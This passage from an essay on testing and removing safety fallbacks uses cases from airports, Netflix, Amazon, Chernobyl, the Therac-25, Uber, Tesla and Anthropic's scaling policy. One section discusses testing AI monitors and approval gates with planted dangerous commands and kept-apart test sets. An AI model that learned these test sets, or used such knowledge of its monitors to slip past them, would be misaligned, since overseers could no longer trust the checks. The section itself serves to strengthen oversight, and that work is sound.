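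The hit rates may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more when the average hit rate approaches 90%, starting with the easiest images.

Airports also hope that planted threats improve detection by making threats less rare. The study can't show whether they do, because it had no comparison group working without them. But if they do, the measured hit rate applies only while the planting continues, and an airport that turned the software off after six months of testing could no longer rely on that rate.

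### Drills that involve the whole organisation

Planted images test one person at one screen, but a drill can also test whether people find the instructions, reach each other and have the authority to act. *Weathering the Unexpected*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes Google's annual disaster exercise, in which staff break live systems and forbid some key experts and managers to help. The first two exercises revealed problems that reading the emergency communications plan would not have. In the first, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the second, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40.

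Another exercise simulated a long power cut at a data centre. The staff needed diesel for the backup generators but did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure. One employee offered to put a six-figure bill on his own credit card. In a simulated earthquake, some teams moved their services from the lost data centre to their own workstations, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters too.

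These exercises occupied hundreds of people for several days, and some caused real outages and lost revenue. Google reduced the danger by requiring a plan for reversing each test. It also let teams skip tests they already knew their services would fail, but expecting to pass was not an accepted reason to skip.

A plant or hospital can run a similar drill by switching off its automation for part of a shift. The drill gives staff practice and shows how long they take to establish steady manual control, which managers can compare with the time a real failure would allow. If a process becomes dangerous within ten minutes, a team that needs forty minutes to take control is not an adequate fallback, even if it completes the drill.

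### Breaking software on purpose

Netflix tests its fallbacks by deliberately making parts of its live service fail. If the personal recommendation system stops working, for example, viewers should see a list of popular titles instead. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) explain in *Automating chaos experiments in production* that engineers trust such fallbacks less because they run less often than the normal code. Their testing platform might simulate a failure of the service that remembers where people stopped watching. It does this for 1% of users and checks whether they and a comparison group of another 1% can still start videos.

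The platform runs these experiments only during working hours and on no more than 5% of traffic in any region, and stops them early if too many viewers have trouble. The experiments revealed incorrect time limits and some services that mattered more to viewers than the services' owners had intended. In one test, a 900-millisecond delay tied up so many parts of the program that the system temporarily served the fallback to everyone. A shorter time limit fixed the problem. Basiri and colleagues do not report whether outages became rarer.

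When testing was voluntary, only a few teams used the platform regularly, so Netflix began to generate experiments automatically. But the automated experiments skip any service that appears unsafe to disrupt, such as one with no fallback. A high pass rate would therefore apply only to services that engineers already expected to handle failures.

Google has also switched off a working service, Chubby, to keep other systems from depending on it too heavily. Chubby helps Google's other programs coordinate, and it was so reliable that teams began to build products that could not work without it. Google's *Service Level Objectives* recommends deliberate outages as one way to prevent such dependence. If real failures have not brought Chubby's availability down to its target in a given quarter, engineers briefly take it offline. A target of 99.99%, for example, would allow 13 minutes of downtime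 a quarter.

The planned outages reveal a new dependency soon after a team creates it, while the people who wrote the code still remember how it works. Such outages suit a service whose users can tolerate a few minutes of disruption. Switching off an automated driver on a freeway to keep the passengers alert would be too dangerous.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Amazon's engineers almost never write software that switches to a different method when the usual one fails. Jacob Gabrielson, one of the company's senior engineers, gives the reasons in Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

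1. The fallback must be worse than the primary in some way, or the system would use it all the time.
2. It runs only when something has already gone wrong, and it may put a sudden load on parts that still work.
3. Engineers can't easily test it, because they would have to reproduce failures across many machines at once.
4. Its bugs can therefore stay hidden for months or years, until nobody remembers how the code works.
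5. So engineers should usually make the primary more reliable, or use both methods all the time.

His main example is an outage at Amazon around 2001. The website had begun to show shipping speeds, which came from a database too slow to answer every request, so each web server kept a cache of recent answers. If its cache failed, the server fell back to querying the database directly. This worked for several months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and the database locked up when every server queried it. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses around the world, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

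A small test would have given false reassurance. Suppose 100 servers each had a cache, and the database could handle direct queries from only ten servers. Engineers could have disabled any ten caches and seen the fallback work every time, even though it was certain to fail when all 100 caches stopped.

This is a good argument against a fallback that runs only in emergencies, but not for having no fallback at all. Amazon itself recommends running both methods continuously and sometimes using the second one's answer even when the first is available. Gabrielson calls this failover instead of fallback, but it still limits harm when the primary fails. If a fallback is essential, Amazon's engineers use it as often as they can in normal service. Removing the second method makes sense for shipping speeds because a page without them does little harm, but going without a fallback is more dangerous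 for a car that loses its main driving software at 30 m/s.

Regular use also produces evidence quickly. If a company handles a million tasks a year and sends 1% of them to its fallback, it gets 10,000 trials a year. If none fail, the upper bound on the fallback's failure rate is 0.03%. But that bound applies to ordinary tasks. The rate can be several times higher on tasks the primary fails, as it was for the second judge in Yang's tests. To measure q, the company still has to collect the primary's failures and try the fallback on them.

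Some fallbacks are used regularly for other reasons. A robotaxi pulls over whenever it drops off a passenger, which tests the pull-over, but only with working sensors and a stopping place chosen in advance. False alarms on Claude Fable 5 also test the switch to a weaker model many times a day. They show that the switch works once a classifier triggers, but not how many dangerous requests the classifier misses.

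### Tests that are too easy

People who recognise a test can do better on it than they would in a real emergency. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the planted images at one airport to look unrealistic. Suppose screeners catch every threat in that third and 70% of the rest. Their measured hit rate would be 80%, but they would catch only 70% of real threats. Scores on such images may still show which screeners are better, while overstating how well all of them perform. People are more tempted to look for signs of a test if their pay depends on the score, as with sentinel tasks.

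A test can also be too easy because it imitates the wrong failure. Basiri and colleagues describe a case in which the rest of Netflix's system handled one service's simulated errors well. In a later real incident, the service's machines were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them. The testing tool could not simulate this failure because it could produce only one kind of error at each point in the system.

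Precautions that make a test safer can also make it less realistic. Netflix runs its experiments during working hours so that engineers are at their desks if something goes wrong. These experiments can show whether the software handles a failure, but not whether the on-call engineer would respond at three in the morning. An operator can test the engineer's response separately, for example by phoning at night about a simulated fault that affects no customers.

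The 3/n bound does not account for any of these problems. If 3,000 planted cases are all obvious, a perfect score shows only that q is below 0.1% on obvious cases. The operator should ask someone outside the team to design some of the tests, then compare the misses in tests with those in real incidents. If the fallback does much worse in real incidents, the tests are too easy.

### When the test caused the disaster

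The most serious objection to testing is that it can cause the kind of accident the test is meant to help prevent. The Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986 began with a test of emergency power. If the plant lost its outside electricity, diesel generators would take about a minute to supply enough power for the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power some of the pumps during that minute. This was a real gap in the plant's protection, and earlier tests had failed to show that the turbine could fill it.

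The electricity grid needed the reactor's output that day, so the test started about ten hours late, with a different shift on duty. The test was planned for a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts, but the reactor's power fell almost to zero, and the operators could raise it to only about 200 megawatts, a level at which this type of reactor was unstable. They still went ahead, and they had blocked an automatic shutdown that would have been triggered when the turbine stopped, so that they could repeat the test if necessary. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reaction instead of reducing it, and the reactor exploded.

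The reactor's design was a major cause, and the operators did not know how dangerous the control rods were. But a strict rule for abandoning the test would have protected them anyway, because the power was far below the planned minimum. Netflix's automatic stop is a rule of this kind. Testers should also leave the other safeguards on while testing one, since an unexpected result is more likely during a test than on an ordinary day.

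The less often the plant needs the fallback, the safer a test must be to be worthwhile. Suppose the fallback is needed once in 1,000 years, and testing it every year instead of every ten years lowers q, the chance that it fails when needed, from 0.1 to 0.01. This prevents an average of 0.09 accidents per 1,000 years but requires 900 extra tests. The extra testing reduces the number of accidents only if each test has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally bad accident.

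Even a harmless test may put the fallback out of service for a while. If the plant keeps running during a test that lasts d years, q rises by about d ÷ T. With λ = 0.02 and an eight-hour test, q is lowest, at about 0.006, when tests are between three and four months apart. Weekly tests would raise q to 0.048, more than four times its value with yearly tests.

Repairs can reduce protection more than tests do. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of safeguards that are tested yearly, either of which is sufficient on its own. If the plant takes both out of service for a month whenever one needs repair, and keeps operating, repairs contribute 57 times as much to q as hidden faults do. The plant could avoid nearly all of the contribution from repairs by disconnecting only the broken safeguard, or by stopping until the repair is complete.

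### Planted cases for AI monitors

An AI monitor is much easier to test than a reactor or a valve, because developers can show it a dangerous command without running the command. They can try thousands of cases in an afternoon. It is harder to choose cases that resemble the failures the monitor will need to catch, and those failures change whenever the developers release a new model.

Developers could keep two sets of planted cases, one that stays fixed from release to release and one drawn from the newest model's failures in internal trials and early use. Comparing the monitor's results on the two sets would distinguish atrophy from harder failures, as the planted errors did for the hospital pharmacist. Developers should keep both sets out of the monitor's training data, because otherwise it may learn the test cases, much as screeners may learn the stored images.

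Developers should also report each kind of danger separately, because miss rates can vary widely, as those of Claude Code's action gate do. This requires more test cases. If a developer divides 300 cases equally among ten kinds of danger and the monitor catches them all, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1% for the whole set but 10% for each kind.

Some planted cases should go through the live system, with a barrier that stops the command from taking effect. Testing the monitor alone would not reveal that someone had forgotten to connect it, as happened with the rule for large invoices in the earlier example. The proof-test formula shows why the timing of tests matters. Suppose each software release has a 2% chance of disabling the monitor, and there are 20 releases a year. Then λ is about 0.4, and with yearly tests the monitor would be out of action about 18% of the time. If developers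 test the monitor before each release takes effect, they can find such a fault before any real work depends on it.

It takes longer to test the people who approve an agent's actions. If 2.9% of their cases are planted, as at the airport, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day needs about 69 working days to see 100 planted ones. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Ten reviewers together would see 100 in about seven days, enough for a rough estimate of the team's average catch rate. Anthropic's study of permission prompts combined people's results in this way. The developer could then learn within two weeks of a release whether the team as a whole catches the new model's mistakes, though not which reviewers need help.

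## When a fallback may be removed, and who decides

Some fallbacks are not worth keeping. For example, Claude Code's permission prompts added little protection once an automated gate was checking the same commands. A proposal to remove a fallback may therefore be right, and should be considered fairly.

### The case for removal

The argument has five steps:

1. The primary has become better at the task than the fallback.
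2. A fallback that can overrule a better primary will replace some right answers with wrong ones.
3. Its false alarms also do harm.
4. The money it costs could prevent more harm elsewhere.
5. So keeping the fallback leaves people worse off.

Robotaxis are a good example. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Suppose a law required a safety driver in every robotaxi, and higher fares sent some passengers back to ordinary cars. If more than 18% of the miles shifted to those cars, injury crashes would rise even if the safety drivers prevented every robotaxi crash.

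That is a strong argument against putting drivers back in the cars. It is a much weaker argument for removing remote assistance or the safe-stop software, because Waymo's cars had both while they set that record. The record also covers only places and conditions where Waymo has already driven. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep encountering situations they have no set response for.

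Human overrides can add more errors than they remove. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 100,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 90 of those errors but also overturns 1% of the right answers, which adds 999 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 1,009. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses tended to occur when the AI alone outperformed the people alone.

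Average accuracy is a poor measure of a fallback meant to prevent rare disasters. The operator can also limit what a reviewer may do. If the reviewer can only hold a case for a second check, most of her 999 mistaken objections cause delays instead of errors.

The cost argument for removing a fallback depends on who gets the savings. Suppose a fallback costs $20 million a year and prevents one death every two years. If safer road crossings save a life for every $4 million, spending the same money on them would save five lives a year. But a company that removes its fallback will usually keep the $20 million. A regulator who accepts this argument should require the company to spend the money on crossings as a condition of removing the fallback.

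The break-even rule can account for all these costs, but it also requires the primary's own failure rate, p. A safety record doesn't measure p, though people who propose a removal often cite a good one as evidence that p is low.

### What a good record measures

Suppose a system has ten accidents in a million trips. An accident happens only when the primary fails and the fallback misses the failure, so the accident rate is the primary's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the fallback misses. If the fallback misses 1% of failures, the primary must have failed about 1,000 times, and all of those failures would have been accidents without the fallback.

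Very different systems can have the same accident record:

| Primary failure rate (p) | Fallback's miss rate (q) | Accidents per million trips | Failures caught | Accidents without the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Removing the fallback is harmless in the last row and disastrous in the first. An operator can tell which row applies from the number of failures the fallback has caught, but not from the accident count, so the operator has to log every activation.

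The number of activations isn't enough to show how many failures the fallback caught, because some activations are spurious. If the log shows 2,000 activations, the operator could replay a random 200 in simulation to see what would have happened without the fallback. If the primary had really failed in 99 of them, the fallback probably caught about 990 failures in all.

Some fallbacks leave no log. A passenger-seat observer who says "watch out" may prevent a crash without anyone recording it, so the operator has to ask for reports of such warnings before deciding that the observer does nothing. Outsiders usually can't do this calculation. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned declined to say how often their remote agents intervene.

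### The Therac-25

The best evidence that a fallback can make a faulty primary look safe comes from two radiation therapy machines. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, which treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that keep the beam off unless the machine is set up safely. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

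Two of the overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. In the first, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor back to correct it. She finished within the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets, so the software missed the change and left parts of the machine set for different treatments. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the 180 the doctor had prescribed.

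The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed an underdose. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue. The camera and intercom might have alerted her to the patient's distress, but the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later.

The Therac-20 had the same software bug as the Therac-25. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that whenever new students began using the Therac-20, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he found that certain ways of editing the settings caused the trips, and he traced them to the bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance on that machine.

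The older machine therefore had a high p and a q close to zero. Each blown fuse was evidence that its software was not safe enough to reuse, though someone who looked only at injuries would have concluded that it was. AECL built its first Therac-25 prototype in 1976, so the Chicago trips may have come too late to influence the design, but they could still have served as a warning to clinics treating patients with the new machine.

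AECL had no good estimate of p from other sources either. Its 1983 safety analysis estimated a 1 in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy, but it left out programming errors. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident, which by the 3/n rule showed only that the risk per patient was probably below 0.6%.

When a Vancouver clinic added its own interlock, AECL called it redundant, but other users disagreed. After the sixth overdose, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe and demanded hardware interlocks. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Nearly 25 years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup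 may fail along with the software it is supposed to guard against.

### Uber's missing layers

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had removed or switched off three safeguards that might have saved her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes all three.

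The first was the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic.

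The second was hard braking by Uber's own software. If the software could not prevent a crash within its normal braking limits, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, instead of braking hard to soften the impact. It relied on the operator to do the rest. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quotes the reason given in the NTSB's preliminary report: "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". This is the false-alarm argument for removal, and it has some merit, since needless hard braking can also cause crashes.

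The third was a second operator in the car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another sat beside them and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. This also removed someone who could help watch the road and who would have noticed if the driver was watching television. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving.

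The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber relied almost entirely on one person for protection, although people are bad at this kind of monitoring, and it rarely checked the video that would have shown whether she was paying attention.

Uber's record had looked good. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its fleet, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. But the cars carried two people for part of that time. The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators they routinely encountered them. If operators sometimes braked for these pedestrians, those takeovers were the best available evidence about p. Uber already had the start of a log, because operators were supposed to mark each takeover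 as critical or not on a tablet.

By December 2018, Uber had restored all three layers. It changed its radars' frequency, worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, and put a second person back in the car. It also let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe, and reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. Uber solved the technical obstacles in nine months, which suggests that it could have done so before testing at 45 mph.

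### Safety monitors in Teslas and second pilots in airliners

Tesla is now making a similar change. It began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company. Bonk (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them by August. Remote operators remain as a fallback.

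The driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles through September and had 24 reported crashes, or about one every 80,000 miles. Cars with monitors had 19. We can't tell from these totals whether removing the monitors made the service more dangerous, because the article doesn't include the monitored cars' mileage. Driverless crashes rose from three a month from May through July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet may also have driven more in those two months.

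Many of the crashes were trivial. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, lists a pothole, a collision at 0.4 mph and a car that another driver hit from behind, though one crash at 5 mph sent someone to hospital. Loynds also notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is inevitable because the reports cover only crashes. Without the total number of takeovers, we can't tell whether remote operators crashed five times in 10,000 takeovers, which may be a good record, or five times in ten, which would be dangerous.

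Tesla presumably knows how often its monitors intervened before it withdrew them. Publishing that number, and how many of those interventions prevented a crash, would do more to justify the removal than another million miles of driving. Tesla has also dropped an 11 p.m. curfew on its driverless cars in Austin, according to Loynds. Relaxing two limits in the same year makes it harder to tell which change is responsible if crashes increase.

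Aviation regulators have been stricter about the second pilot. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests, and some people expect airliners to eventually have only one pilot on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research in 2025 which concluded that nobody could adequately demonstrate, with current cockpits, that letting one pilot rest during cruise would be as safe as keeping two at the controls. The concerns included a pilot falling ill, grogginess after waking, and the loss of cross-checking.

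Aviation's accident record can't show whether flying with one pilot would be safe, because it comes from airline flights with two. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in a million, and the other pilot always lands safely. In 30 million flights a year, this would happen 30 times and cause no accidents. With only one pilot on board, those 30 flights would depend entirely on automation or help from the ground. EASA could reach its conclusion without waiting for a crash because it expected the people proposing the change to show that it was safe.

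### Rules that hold a fallback in place

Nuclear regulators tie permission to operate to the state of the safeguards. A US reactor's licence lists the safety equipment that must be working. If some of it fails, the operator must repair it within a fixed time or take a specified action, often shutting the reactor down. The limit for repairing one of two emergency diesel generators is often 72 hours, though some plants have longer.

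The time limit, which Bhopal's managers did not have, is a compromise between safety and needless shutdowns. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and its remaining generator fails on 1% of demands. The chance of losing all power is then about 1 in 120,000 if the plant runs for 72 hours with one generator, and 1 in 1,000 if it runs that way for a year.

Software could enforce the same kind of rule on an AI agent. If the monitor stopped responding, the agent would immediately lose permission to delete files or make payments but could continue reading and drafting. The company would lose money while the monitor was broken, which would give its managers a reason to fix it but also a reason not to admit that it was broken. The rule should therefore depend on scheduled tests rather than the managers' judgement.

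California uses staged permits to control when a company may remove the safety driver. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, and the company must also prepare a safety case.

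The mileage alone proves little about safety. A car that completes 50,000 miles without a serious crash has shown only that it probably has fewer than one every 17,000 miles, and Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death. The order of the stages and the reported data are more useful. Companies must now report system failures and hard braking, which can reveal problems that caused no crash. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, speed, location or weather conditions, so it can respond to a problem without imposing a full ban.

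A ring-fenced budget protects a fallback from cuts by reserving money that managers can't spend on anything else. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. The minimum should rise with the workload, because a fixed sum would soon provide too little for each task. If a company spends $10 million a year monitoring a billion tasks, it spends one cent per task, but only a tenth of a cent once the agent does ten billion. Managers should also be free to move the money from a useless fallback to a better one, because otherwise the budget would protect useless fallbacks as well as useful ones.

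AI companies have recently begun letting outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

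Assessors with this kind of access could check claims that outsiders have to take on trust. If a company said a monitor had caught nothing important for a year, they could read the activation log and replay some of the cases. They could publish the evidence, but they wouldn't have the power to keep the monitor running, and a company that invited them in could presumably end their access.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

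Companies can also remove a fallback that is a promise. In September 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and committed to pause development and deployment if the safeguards for the next capability threshold weren't ready in time. On 24 February 2026, it released a third version of the policy that removed this commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be hard to judge. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build some safeguards for the most capable models, including protection against theft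 by the most capable states.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it stopped and others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Whether that argument works depends on how rivals respond. Suppose three developers each add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the total falls from 3% to 2%, unless the other two become more dangerous. The pause does harm overall only if it raises each rival's contribution above 1.5 points. That could happen if the rivals win the paused company's customers and rely on its safety research. The pause could also lower their contributions, since a pause by a leading company might persuade governments to act.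 Anthropic has not shown which outcome is more likely, and probably no one could.

Critics were more concerned with trust than with this calculation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer rely on such promises from AI companies. Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

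Even so, Williams and Freund ended up with a more favourable view than they started with. A footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

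Unlike AECL and Uber, Anthropic announced the change, explained it, and made it before its models reached the higher levels. It also kept its existing safeguards. The new policy adds published safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. But the goals aren't binding, the company grades its own progress, and the policy requires independent review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

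The main weakness is that Anthropic does not cite a fall in the danger as a reason. It removed the commitment to pause because keeping it had become more burdensome and, in the company's view, less useful. Those can be good reasons, but Anthropic would have borne the burden of a pause and also decided that it no longer had to promise one. It lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when a technology changes this fast, but a company that can rewrite its commitments every month is not much constrained by them.

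### A test for removal

A sound removal would go through six steps:

1. Find out why the fallback exists and which failures it is meant to catch.
2. Set the criteria for removal before looking at the evidence.
3. Log every activation and establish whether the primary had really failed.
4. Compare removal with repairing the fallback or replacing it with something cheaper.
5. Withdraw it in stages, starting where a failure would do least harm, and keep the means to restore it.
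6. Give the decision to someone who doesn't gain from the saving.

The first step is easy to skip when the people who installed the fallback have left. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody undoes them by accident. The case of Uber's second operator shows why the record should cover everything a safeguard does, including work that isn't in anyone's job description.

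For the second step, an operator might decide to remove a fallback only if the primary needs it less than once in a million trips. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about three million trips with no necessary activations. If the operator chose the threshold after seeing the log, it could always find one that the log satisfied.

Logging should come before any trial withdrawal because it provides the same information much more safely. In the earlier example, the system has a thousand hidden failures per million trips. If the operator removes the fallback from 1% of trips, it will discover the problem through about ten accidents in 10,000 trips. Keeping the fallback and logging those same trips would reveal the problem through about ten activations, probably with no accidents.

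A staged withdrawal needs a limit, such as two serious failures in a month, that automatically restores the fallback. It also needs trained staff who are available to return. Uber could put a second person in its cars within months, but AECL took more than two years after the Tyler accidents to complete its changes to the Therac-25. An operator that dismisses its whole control room may find that the trained staff have other jobs by the time it needs them, so it should keep a small team until the last stage is over.

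Choosing who decides is difficult because people who gain nothing from a removal can also be biased. A regulator will be blamed for an accident after a removal but rarely for the cost of a useless safeguard, so it may never approve a removal. Criteria fixed in advance also help counter this bias. If the log meets them, the regulator should have to allow the removal or publish its reasons for refusing.

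Leveson and Turner quote a proposal by the Canadian physicist J. A. Rawlinson for an independent panel to analyse the safety of each new type of accelerator before clinics use it. A similar panel could decide whether a manufacturer may drop an interlock. A small firm that wants to stop reviewing its AI agent's payments is unlikely to get a panel, but its insurer could decide. The insurer would pay for some of the extra losses and wouldn't receive the money saved on reviewers' salaries. It would need to see the activation log first, and it should hold the premium steady until the withdrawal is complete, so that it doesn't profit from approving the change.
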